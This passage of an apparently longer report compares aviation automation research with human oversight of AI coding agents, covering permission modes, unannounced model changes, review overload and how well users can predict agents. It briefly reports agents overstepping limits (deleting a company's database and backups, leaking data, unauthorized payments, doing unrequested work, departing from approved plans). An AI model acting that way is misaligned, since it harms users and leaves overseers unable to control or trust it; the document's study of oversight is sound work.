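Dekker and Woods argue that the accidents reveal a general risk, not just a design error with an engineering fix. Two accidents, chosen because they illustrate the argument so clearly, cannot show how common that risk is. A second sensor and a check that the two agreed might well have prevented both crashes, but adding them would not have made pilots aware that the function existed. The critics can therefore be right about these crashes without refuting the wider argument. In the slides of his 2025 seminar, Woods extends the warning to AI agents and expects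 misbehavior to have greater consequences as people give more authority to more capable software.

Anthropic handled a change to Claude Code's default mode much more openly. On 7 August 2026 it announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had not chosen a default would get a notice in the product, and users who had chosen a different one might be asked once whether to switch. Defaults set by Team administrators did not change. Enterprise customers kept their existing default for the time being, and Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before changing it. Nearly everyone affected could therefore learn of the change, but a one-time notice is easy to dismiss, and a colleague who later uses the same machine would not see it.

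Smaller changes come with new versions of the harness. Until version 2.1.302, an unattended run with no permission mode set could start in auto mode under some configurations. Since then, such runs have started in Manual, where the harness refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged approval in advance. A script that worked before the update may now have some of its actions refused. The documentation records this change, but the script's author has to read it to find out.

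### Changes in the service behind the agent

The provider's service can change without any update on the user's computer. Claude Sonnet 5 is the default classifier in auto mode, but another model takes over if the user's provider doesn't have it available or the organization's policy excludes it. Anthropic has also been moving the reviews onto its own servers, with different start dates for different kinds of session. The status bar shows "auto mode on" in all these cases. A user can check a status page in the program to see whether the server is set to review the session, and can search a debugging log to identify the classifier model. A user who doesn't check may not learn that a different model is now judging the agent's commands.

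The main model can change in the same way, sometimes by accident. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router chose between a faster model and one that reasoned for longer. On the first day the router failed for several hours, and users could judge which model was answering only by the quality of the answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on X the next day that the fault had made GPT-5 seem much less capable and that the company would make it clearer which model was answering.

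In a postmortem published in September 2025, Anthropic described a longer episode from that summer, in which three overlapping faults degraded Claude's answers. One fault, which began on 5 August, at first sent less than 1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. Users complained during August, but Anthropic wrote that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

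Neither company had ordered these changes, and Anthropic took weeks to understand its own. By contrast, Boeing knew what it had added to the 737 Max. A provider cannot announce a change that it has not detected. Users are also poorly placed to detect it, because a model's answers vary from one request to the next and its behavior may shift for reasons within the model itself. A programmer who gets a poor answer may simply have asked a hard question, so the answer is a less clear sign of trouble than an aircraft descending at 6,000 feet a minute.

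### Certified aircraft and hosted models

An airliner's manufacturer needs the regulator's approval to change flight software, and the software does not change during a flight. A hosted model can change between two requests in the same session, without outside approval or an installation step that the user might notice. In this respect, an agent's supervisor has a harder task than a pilot, who keeps track of transitions within a fixed set of rules, because the agent's rules may change too.

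The 737 Max weakens the contrast, because it went through certification and pilots still did not know about MCAS. According to Dekker and Woods, Boeing kept MCAS out of the safety case, the argument and evidence that the aircraft was safe, and worked to keep it from needing extra tests. When a Boeing representative asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS, the company's test pilots dismissed the concern. A warning that should have appeared when two sensors disagreed did not work on 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing knew this, but the Federal Aviation Administration learned of it only after the first crash.

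Certification can force a manufacturer to disclose a change only if the manufacturer presents it as important. Approval also doesn't guarantee that the supervisor can follow the change. The three versions of flight management software that gave 737-300 pilots so much trouble were all in service at one airline at the same time.

The 737 Max case still leaves two differences between hosted models and aircraft. A provider that finds a fault in a hosted model can correct it for every user within hours, whereas an airline has to modify its aircraft one by one. Aircraft, however, are easier to investigate. After an accident, investigators can establish which software was on board and compare its logic with recorded flight data, as the NTSB did with the Asiana autothrottle. A user whose agent behaved strangely usually cannot find out which servers and configuration handled the requests, because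 only the provider has those records. Unless the provider investigates and publishes its findings, the user cannot tell whether the service changed or an unchanged service gave a poor answer.

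## Work that moves to the supervisor instead of disappearing

A supervisor who always knows the mode can still be overloaded, because automation often moves work instead of removing it. Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for a common form of this, in which automation saves work when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot. In 1988 he predicted that people would look back on the period as "the era of clumsy automation." The National Academies quote this remark but explain "clumsy" more broadly, as hard to operate, likely to cause errors and sometimes a source of extra work. Later researchers focused mainly on timing. Sarter and Woods observe that new technology makes new demands on people, and that these tend to come during the busiest or most critical periods.

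### A late change of runway

*Workload management in a 2-man flight deck* (De Winter, 2015) gives an airline captain's account of a typical case. An aircraft is taxiing toward takeoff, with one pilot steering and the other monitoring, when the controller assigns a different runway. The monitoring pilot checks the new taxi route and then has to stop monitoring to change the departure route in the flight computer, find the matching chart and compare the two. The same pilot then recalculates takeoff performance and types in more entries. The other pilot checks the entries and goes over the new departure aloud. A wrong figure can make the tail strike the runway on takeoff, and a wrong turn while the pilots are making these changes can take the aircraft onto a runway in use.

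On the ground, the crew can stop the aircraft until they have finished, but they cannot do so on approach. At Paris Charles de Gaulle, which has runways north and south of the terminals, controllers sometimes switch an arriving aircraft from one side to the other, and the crew has to reprogram the flight computer while the aircraft descends. Some flight computers can hold a second plan that the pilots prepare in cruise and activate with a few keystrokes. But crews often use that second plan for the neighboring runway, in the hope of a shorter taxi, or for their next flight. De Winter thinks controllers should not change the runway on a straight-in approach once the aircraft has less than 20 miles to fly.

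Other pilots reported similar trouble. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied Boeing 757 crews at two U.S. airlines for three years and found them enthusiastic about the aircraft but divided about its effect on their workload. In his slides for *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, he noted that workload could go up or down, and that pilots looked outside less when near an airport. According to Sarter and Woods, many of the 54 data-entry problems in the 737-300 survey arose under time pressure, and some contributed to aircraft leaving their assigned altitude.

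Six pilots in that survey described trouble getting out of the mode that flies the final approach. In one case, the controller suddenly told a crew to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left. The crew tried the two modes that would normally do this, but neither would engage, so they switched off all the automation and flew by hand.

These are pilots' reports, not measurements of workload. They are also compatible with automation greatly reducing a crew's total work, since the crew may gain an hour of rest in cruise and lose two minutes on approach. The objection to clumsy automation is that the two minutes on approach matter more than the hour in cruise.

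### Bainbridge on the tasks that remain

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, focuses more on the kind of work left to the operator than on when it arrives. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of others. These include two hard tasks, watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

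Taking over requires skills that people keep only by using them. An operator who has watched a plant run itself for months may no longer judge well when to adjust it or by how much. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to rescue an automated plant quickly doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

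Watching is also hard, because a computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has little basis for overruling it. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work.

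Her paper supports its argument with scattered studies, and parts of it were predictions. She reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never acquire. Similarly, programmers who learned to write code before agents existed can draw on that experience when they review an agent's work, but newcomers may not be able to gain it. So far, there is better evidence about where the work goes than about what happens to supervisors' skills.

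### Where the work goes in software development

Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

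They reached that point in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This average covers the 564 developers with at least three active months. Merged pull requests per engineer, including engineers who produced none that month, show a 2.31-fold increase. He and his colleagues attribute only part of this to AI. Their main estimate, from comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

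Human review did not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while an AI tool reviewed about 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Human reviewers wrote comments on 21 percent of pull requests, down from about 39 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

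Some of the work therefore moved to colleagues and some to other software, and some of the careful human reading stopped. It is unclear whether this did any harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss outages, defects that surface later, and code that is hard to maintain.

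Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 percent, but the projects they worked on rose by only 50 percent and their releases (packaged versions for users) by 30 percent.

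The researchers explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human effort. A simplified version shows how strong the limit is. If code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight, a stage produces

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

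With both inputs at 1, output is 1. If human effort stays at 1 and the amount of code grows without limit, output rises only to about 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights.

Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from the shrinking gains and did not observe how reviewers spent their time. The gains might also shrink because developers put more into each release, or write a lot of code that isn't worth releasing. The company study supports their explanation because it recorded reviews directly, though only at one firm that was unusually keen on AI.

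Neither study shows clumsy automation in the full sense, because neither shows that the extra work arrives at the worst moment. In the cockpit, the pilot who uses the automation also has to reprogram it, whereas a developer who uses an agent may save time while a colleague gets a longer review queue. A manager who looks only at the number of merged pull requests will see the gain but not the extra review work.

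### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Bainbridge's operators lost their skills because the machine did the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same happens to people who oversee agents. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, and the plans, tool calls and results arrive faster than anyone can read them carefully. Users cope by taking shortcuts. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

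Developers often train models on human feedback, and if they count a tired user's quick approval as a success, they may end up rewarding confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. That would make careful oversight even less likely.

This is a position paper with no original measurements of these effects. The evidence it cites is strongest for the shortcuts. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for lost ability is weaker. It includes research on deskilling under automation, developers' accounts of growing distant from their code, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay writers were handing over a task, not supervising an agent, and a difference in brain activity during a task does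 not show lost ability.

Mitchell and colleagues infer the training loop from separate findings and call it a potential loop. One of these findings is that users prefer models that agree with them, even when the agreement makes the users' judgment worse.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder than using a search engine, but it does not show that people get worse at it with time.

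Researchers could test that by planting errors in agents' work and counting how many a group of people catches before and after several months of supervising, then comparing the results with those of a group that kept doing the work by hand. The silent approvals at the company He and colleagues studied can't settle the question, because reviewers with twice the load would probably comment on a smaller share of changes even if their skills were intact.

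### How many agents one person can supervise

Even supervisors who keep their skills have limited time. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at a research organization who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. One, who ran five or six, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine." The developers also sometimes didn't notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer.

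Researchers who study how people control robots have a simple formula for the upper limit, called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a coding agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4. While the supervisor attends to one agent, the other three work. Each time the supervisor becomes free, one of them has just finished, so the supervisor is always busy and no agent waits.

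This works only if the requests are evenly spaced. If the supervisor starts all four agents together, all four need attention at minute 12. The first gets it immediately, and the others wait 4, 8 and 12 minutes. With perfectly regular agents this happens only once, because the delays spread out the next round of requests. But real tasks vary in length, so the requests keep bunching. The table shows the long-run result if times vary at random around the same averages of 12 and 4 minutes. It uses a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times and a supervisor who never takes a break.

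| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before an agent gets attention | Average number of agents working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 2.4 minutes | 2.0 |
| 4 | 79% | 4.2 minutes | 2.4 |
| 5 | 89% | 6.5 minutes | 2.7 |
| 6 | 95% | 9.3 minutes | 2.8 |

With four agents, the supervisor is now idle a fifth of the time, yet each request waits more than four minutes on average. Going from three agents to six adds less than one working agent. The times are invented, but the example suggests why experienced users might settle on about three sessions.

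The formula also assumes that interaction time is constant, which is doubtful. A supervisor who returns to an agent has to remember what it was doing, much as Bainbridge's operators needed time to get a feel for the plant. If remembering adds two minutes, interaction time rises to six minutes and the fan-out drops from four to three.

A more capable agent doesn't necessarily let one person supervise more agents either. If each agent can work alone for 36 minutes and still needs only 4 minutes of attention, one person can supervise ten. But a longer run usually produces more to check. If review time grows in proportion, to 12 minutes, the fan-out is 36 ÷ 12 + 1, which is four again.

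### Work that can wait and work that cannot

An agent that waits nine minutes for an answer loses only time, whereas an aircraft on approach would have landed or crashed by then. Bainbridge made the same distinction between processes that an operator can shut down with little loss and those, such as an aircraft in flight, that someone has to keep stable. Most coding agents are of the first kind, because the files don't change while the harness waits for a reply.

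An agent's supervisor therefore tends to face a queue of questions or a long review at the end. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produced 34 to 47 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, while an average adult reads about five. At those rates, an hour of continuous output would take more than six hours to read. Someone has to decide which parts don't need to be read.

The analogy with clumsy automation is weaker than it first appears, because a developer can usually leave a review until the next morning, while a pilot cannot postpone the reprogramming. But people who can wait may still not take the time to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests that needed a substantive review waited longer than before, and the company kept up with its output by letting more of the work bypass human reviewers. The pressure came from the volume of work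 and the target, not from any consequence of a reviewer taking another hour.

An agent's supervisor can face the same kind of time pressure as a pilot, most clearly when the harness allows an irreversible action without asking. Mitchell and colleagues say agents can delete files, leak private data and make unauthorized payments. Pausing the agent doesn't help once the action is complete, and the agent that deleted a company's database and backups took only seconds. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

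Pausing an agent also doesn't stop what is happening around it. If an agent is repairing an online shop that has gone down, customers cannot buy anything while it waits for approval. If the supervisor stops an agent halfway through moving records from one database to another, both databases may be left unusable. The supervisor then has to find out quickly what the agent has done and decide whether to finish the move or undo it, and is likely to know less about the state of the move than someone who had been doing it by hand.

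## Predicting what the automation will do next

A supervisor who can predict the automation knows when it will need attention and can prepare before the workload builds. In their survey, Sarter and Woods asked 737-300 pilots what had surprised them, but pilots cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they have never encountered. For another study in the same 1993 report, the researchers designed a simulated flight to expose such gaps.

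### A flight with questions built in

Twenty airline pilots each flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator, which took about 60 minutes. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in regular service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for it and averaged more than 5,000 flying hours, but none in a computerized cockpit. An instructor played the copilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer took notes and introduced failures.

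Some of the tests were events, such as a new instruction from the controller or the loss of a radio signal. Others were questions about what the automation would do, mostly asked during quiet phases while the simulation kept running. Sarter and Woods wanted pilots to answer in the middle of a flight, because someone who can recite a rule in a classroom may still fail to apply it in the air.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach. But more than 14 showed gaps on each of seven less common tasks.

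| Task | What the pilots knew |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 of 20 included the step of disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main thrust labels on the annunciator during the takeoff roll | 5 named both; 3 named neither |
| Say when go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | 5 knew the altitude; 8 knew only that it depends on altitude |
| Leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the radio beams to the runway | 3 knew all three ways; 7 knew none |
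| Explain how the automation holds its speed in two types of programmed descent | 9 knew for one type, 8 for the other |
| Say where each type of descent ends | 12 knew for one type, 9 for the other |
| Say what happens if the glideslope, the beam that guides the descent, fails | 54 percent knew for a failure above 1,500 feet, 15 percent for one below |

The two rows about programmed descents fit the total of more than 14 only if the researchers counted a half-correct answer as a gap. The 54 percent in the last row is not a whole number of pilots out of 20, so some pilots probably did not answer that question.

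A pilot may need to leave approach mode quickly, for instance when a controller orders a turn to avoid another aircraft. Six pilots thought pressing the approach button a second time would do this, but it has no effect at that stage. When the glideslope failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although its indications had disappeared from the display they were looking at.

### Knowing a rule without using it

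The answer to the question about the aborted takeoff depended on whether the airplane had reached 64 knots. At the start of the takeoff roll, the 737-300's autothrottle pushes the engines to takeoff thrust. If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back and lets go, they move forward again. At 64 knots the autothrottle switches to a hold mode, and after that the levers stay where the pilot puts them. So a pilot who aborts at 100 knots only has to pull the levers back, but a pilot who aborts at 40 knots also has to disconnect the autothrottle.

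Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling back the levers, reversing thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the experimenters asked about it directly, three of the 16 realized their mistake. Two more were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Excluding the three who corrected themselves, 13 of the 20 pilots (65 percent) did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff, according to Sarter and Woods. One of the four who answered correctly at once thought disconnecting it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

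The three who corrected themselves had inert knowledge, which a person can state when prompted but does not apply when it is needed. They would probably have passed a written test on the autothrottle. More facts about the system would not have helped them, because they did not connect a fact they already knew to a takeoff at low speed.

Because the pilots described an abort rather than performing one, their answers are good evidence of what they could predict but weaker evidence of what they would have done on a runway. The two who said they would have held the levers argued afterward that holding them would be enough. Sarter and Woods doubted it, since a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to keep holding them.

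Many of the pilots had also been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one of them said after the flight. In the earlier surveys, only about a fifth of pilots had agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods saw this difference as some sign of overconfidence, particularly among the experienced pilots. The comparison is rough, because a statement about "modes and features" is much vaguer than a question about 40 knots.

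### What hours in the cockpit correct

Experience helped a great deal with some difficulties and less with others.

| Difficulty | Of the 6 pilots in training | Of the 14 experienced pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a target but forgot to engage a mode for it | 5 | 2 |
| Could not describe how to program a temporary descent to avoid traffic | 5 | 0 |
| Could not say what the automation does if the selected climb is too steep | 6 | 5 |
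| Had trouble using lateral navigation to follow a course away from a radio beacon | 6 | 7 |
| Engaged approach mode without first lowering the selected altitude, so the aircraft did not descend | 3 | 5 |

The six pilots in training forgot to engage a mode nine times in total, and the two experienced pilots forgot once each. Sarter and Woods suggest that the layout of the controls was the cause. In most cases the pilot had typed the target into the keyboard unit, but the button for the mode was on a different panel. A human copilot would not have needed the extra step of engaging a mode. A pilot who makes this mistake usually finds out during the same flight, because the aircraft does not go where it should.

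Experienced pilots had also learned which tools to avoid. Thirteen of the 14 chose a simple mode on the panel to follow the course away from the beacon. Five of the six pilots in training chose lateral navigation, which works only if the pilot first creates a waypoint for the aircraft to fly toward. The simpler mode was the better choice at low altitude, but pilots who keep to a few familiar methods seldom discover the gaps in their knowledge of the others.

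Pilots hardly ever abort a takeoff at low speed, so ordinary flying does not correct a wrong belief about how the autothrottle behaves when they do. Training may even reinforce the belief. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, points out that pilots usually practice aborts at high speed, near the point where they must commit to the takeoff. Airlines have good reason to practice these aborts, which are the most dangerous. But at that speed the autothrottle is in its hold mode, so pulling the levers back works every time.

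Javaux measures a task's complexity by the mental resources a person needs to do it to a given standard. With the 64-knot condition, the pilot has to check the speed and remember two procedures instead of one. The button that holds the current altitude also requires two procedures. Normally the pilot just presses it, but once the aircraft is following the beams to the runway, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot, turn off both flight directors and re-engage the autopilot before the button will work.

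In a later article, *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems*, Javaux (2002) connected users' knowledge of a system with implicit learning, which is learning from using something without setting out to study it. This suggests how a condition can drop out of a mental model. If the speed is above 64 knots in every abort a pilot practices, the condition never makes a difference, so nothing reminds the pilot of it. The rule "above 64 knots, pull the levers back" gradually becomes "pull the levers back," which is easier to remember and has never failed.

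A larger study also found that flying hours alone do not correct pilots' mental models. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain incidents in which a properly working autopilot had done something unexpected, and analyzed 178 questionnaires. Rank, years of flying, flight hours and experience with automation had no significant relation to how well the pilots explained the incidents.

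The type of incident mattered much more. In one, the aircraft flew through the radio beam it was supposed to join and had to return from the other side. Among pilots asked about this incident, 83 percent gave only acceptable explanations. A pilot flying by hand would also have overshot the beam by approaching it too fast and at too sharp an angle. In another incident, the autopilot had already begun to level off when the pilot selected a new altitude, and it did not respond to the change. Nothing in manual flying works like that, and 49 percent explained it correctly. Only 21 percent could explain why an aircraft on a programmed descent had missed its altitude restrictions. The outcome depended on calculations the pilots could not see.

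These pilots were explaining an outcome they already knew, which is easier than predicting it. Some of the incidents also may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. Still, the results suggest that pilots understand automation best when it faces the same problem as a human pilot. People who supervise AI agents have more reason than pilots to rely on a comparison with humans, since an agent takes instructions and reports back in ordinary language.

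### How developers anticipate an agent

In *Do large language models perform the way people expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan set out to measure the human generalization function, their term for how people get from what they have seen a model do to what they expect of it elsewhere. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark that cites their paper, concerns the predictability of models' scores instead. A direct counterpart to the simulator study would ask users what an agent is about to do and compare their answers with what it did. More recent evidence on users is less direct and comes from how they supervise agents.

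For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Nearly all used agents several times a week. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into writing standing instructions and drafting a plan with the agent beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterward.

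Many developers relied on the plan again when reviewing the agent's work. They assumed it accurately described what the agent had done, and judged the work by how good the plan looked. One said they objected to anything in the plan that seemed wrong, but added, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had built a workflow around detailed specifications so that the model could "blindly follow" a list of tasks.

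A plan makes an agent easier to predict because it rules out many things the agent might otherwise do. But like any other instruction, a plan does not bind the agent unless the harness enforces it. The plan is only a prediction of the work, so developers who read it instead of the finished code can't tell whether the agent followed it.

The interviews do not show how often this goes wrong, because Dhanorkar and colleagues did not compare the plans with what the agents then did. The developers may have been right most of the time. They also gave agents small tasks, which left less room for the agents to depart from the plan, and many tested the results. The same habit would be riskier on longer tasks.

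Elsewhere in the interviews, the developers described agents as hard to predict. One said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. Another had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part of the project. A third thought that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Like the pilots who preferred the simple modes, these developers tried to keep the outcome predictable, in their case by splitting large jobs into pieces they could test separately.

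Asking the agent about itself may not help much either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' statements about their own behavior predicted that behavior no better than their statements about capable AI agents in general did.

### Expectations borrowed from people

The developers could not count on agents to fill in what is obvious in a vague request and ask about the rest, as an experienced colleague would. One made a point of writing "do this in Python" even when the language seemed obvious. Another described asking for a program for a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. A human programmer would see that the length of the stop should be adjustable, but an agent might write code that works only for that trip.

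*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured something similar in language models, using some questions that lacked information needed to tell what they referred to. The models sometimes asked for the missing information. When they answered instead, they first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of 471 cases, and 52 percent of the 471 answers were wrong. People who guess what a question means often say so, and a user who expects the same from a model will take the lack of a warning as a sign that the question was clear.

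The models' tone was not much help in spotting wrong answers. Across all questions, the models hedged in 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones. Given a random pair of answers, one right and one wrong, someone who used the hedging to pick out the wrong one would succeed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. These were single answers, so the figures may not carry over to agents, which can run a test and discover their own mistakes.

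It is sometimes reasonable to expect automation to understand a request as a person would. A pilot who entered a heading and forgot the mode was wrong to expect this of the aircraft, but a programmer who asks an agent to "fix the login page" without naming a file can reasonably expect it to find the right one. Agents interpret incomplete requests far better than a 1980s flight computer did. This makes their failures harder to anticipate, because the user has usually seen the same kind of request succeed.

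### Whether it helps to know how the model works

People tend to supervise machines with fixed rules better when they understand how the machines work. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding unsafe behavior than drivers who knew only how to operate it. Rismani and colleagues tested whether the same holds for an AI writing assistant.

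The researchers gave 48 people with little knowledge of such tools up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. When a participant pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. Two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar error. Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions.

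The longer video improved people's understanding, as measured by a short quiz. But those who watched it handed in letters with more errors per word, a moderate, statistically significant difference (0.67 standard deviations). In an exploratory analysis, they also accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. They rated the assistant as easier to use, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rismani and colleagues think one possible reason for these results is that the explanation made people trust the assistant too much.

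This result calls for caution. By chance, 16 of the 24 people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the long one. The researchers found no sign that this explained why people accepted faulty suggestions. But the check they describe does not cover errors in the finished letters, which could also come from text that participants wrote themselves. The difference also went the other way in a pilot study with eight people, where those who knew more about the system accepted 11 percent of faulty suggestions and the others accepted 22 percent.

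The experiment also measured whether people caught errors, not whether they could predict them. Even so, it suggests why an explanation may help a user of AI less than it helps a pilot. A pilot who learns the 64-knot rule can work out exactly when the levers will move. The video explained how a language model continues a text, but participants could not use that knowledge to work out which of the five suggestions was faulty. The errors came from an extra step that the researchers added for the experiment, and their outline of the video does not mention it. The assistant used GPT-3.5, a very old model by 2026, but its age matters less than usual because the errors were deliberate.

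### A rule and a rate

A definite rule can usually correct a pilot's wrong prediction. The 737-300 does the same thing every time a takeoff is aborted at 40 knots, so the manufacturer can put the rule in a manual. Pilots can learn it without ever aborting a takeoff, and one surprise in a simulator is enough to teach those who missed it.

An agent may handle the same request differently a second time, even if nobody has changed anything. Even the writing assistant, which sent the text to the model once each time the user pressed Tab, got back 15 possible continuations. An agent chooses among possible continuations at every step, and each result becomes part of the context for the next, so a small early difference can lead to a different piece of work.

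What a user learns from experience is therefore a rate, not a rule. One developer in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke of getting a sense of what an agent gets wrong and what it gets right almost all the time. Such a sense is useful for deciding what to delegate, but it takes many observations to build. Suppose an agent succeeds at a certain kind of task nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of ten successes in a row is

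0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

About a third of users would see no failure in their first ten tasks and might conclude that the agent never fails. Even 20 successes in a row do not rule out a substantial failure rate. The highest rate *p* still compatible with them, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, satisfies

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.14, or about one failure in seven.

Practice gives an agent's user one advantage over a pilot. A pilot may never abort a takeoff at low speed in a career, while a developer can give an agent 20 similar tasks in a week. But the developer learns from them only by finding out which ones failed. Someone who checks the plan and skims the result will record some failures as successes and overestimate how often the agent succeeds. The user also has to start counting again when the provider replaces the model, because the old estimate is out of date.

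Some of an agent's behavior comes from fixed rules in the harness, and users can make the same kind of mistake about those rules as the 737 pilots made. For example, someone who uses Claude Code's auto mode for months without triggering the rule that makes it go back to asking for approval has little reason to remember that rule. One encounter would be enough to correct the mistake, if the user recognizes the behavior as a rule of the harness and doesn't attribute it to the model's unpredictability.

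## Approving each action before it happens

A supervisor who cannot predict what an agent will do can still require it to get approval before it acts. Human-factors researchers call this management by consent. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person stops it. Claude Code's Manual mode uses management by consent for most risky commands, while bypass permissions and auto mode use management by exception.

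When an agent needs consent for each action, nothing happens until somebody agrees. This protects the user only if that person can recognize a bad action from what is on the screen.

### Where the two arrangements come from

Management by exception is older than computers. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 article by Dekker and Woods, traces it to early writers on factory management. Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that an assistant should read all the reports and mark the exceptions before the manager saw them. In the 1970s, engineers gave the assistant's job to computers. The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up a ten-level scale of supervisory control. At level five, the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves, and at level six, the supervisor has a limited time to veto it.

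When Dekker and Woods wrote, aviation planners wanted to let pilots choose their own routes and have air traffic controllers step in only for exceptions. Dekker and Woods showed four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a still radar picture of this future airspace, in which one aircraft had lost its radio, and asked them to resolve the situation. If the controllers intervened early, they would have to restrict many aircraft before anyone knew which were at risk, and they doubted they could handle so many at once. Waiting would leave them fewer aircraft to take over but little time to do it. The group did not agree on any of the options and ended up leaving the controllers out of the solution.

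A discussion among six people about a still picture cannot show how often this would happen in practice. But the dilemma is general, because a supervisor who waits for better evidence has less time to act on it. An alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, since somebody has to decide in advance how early it should sound.

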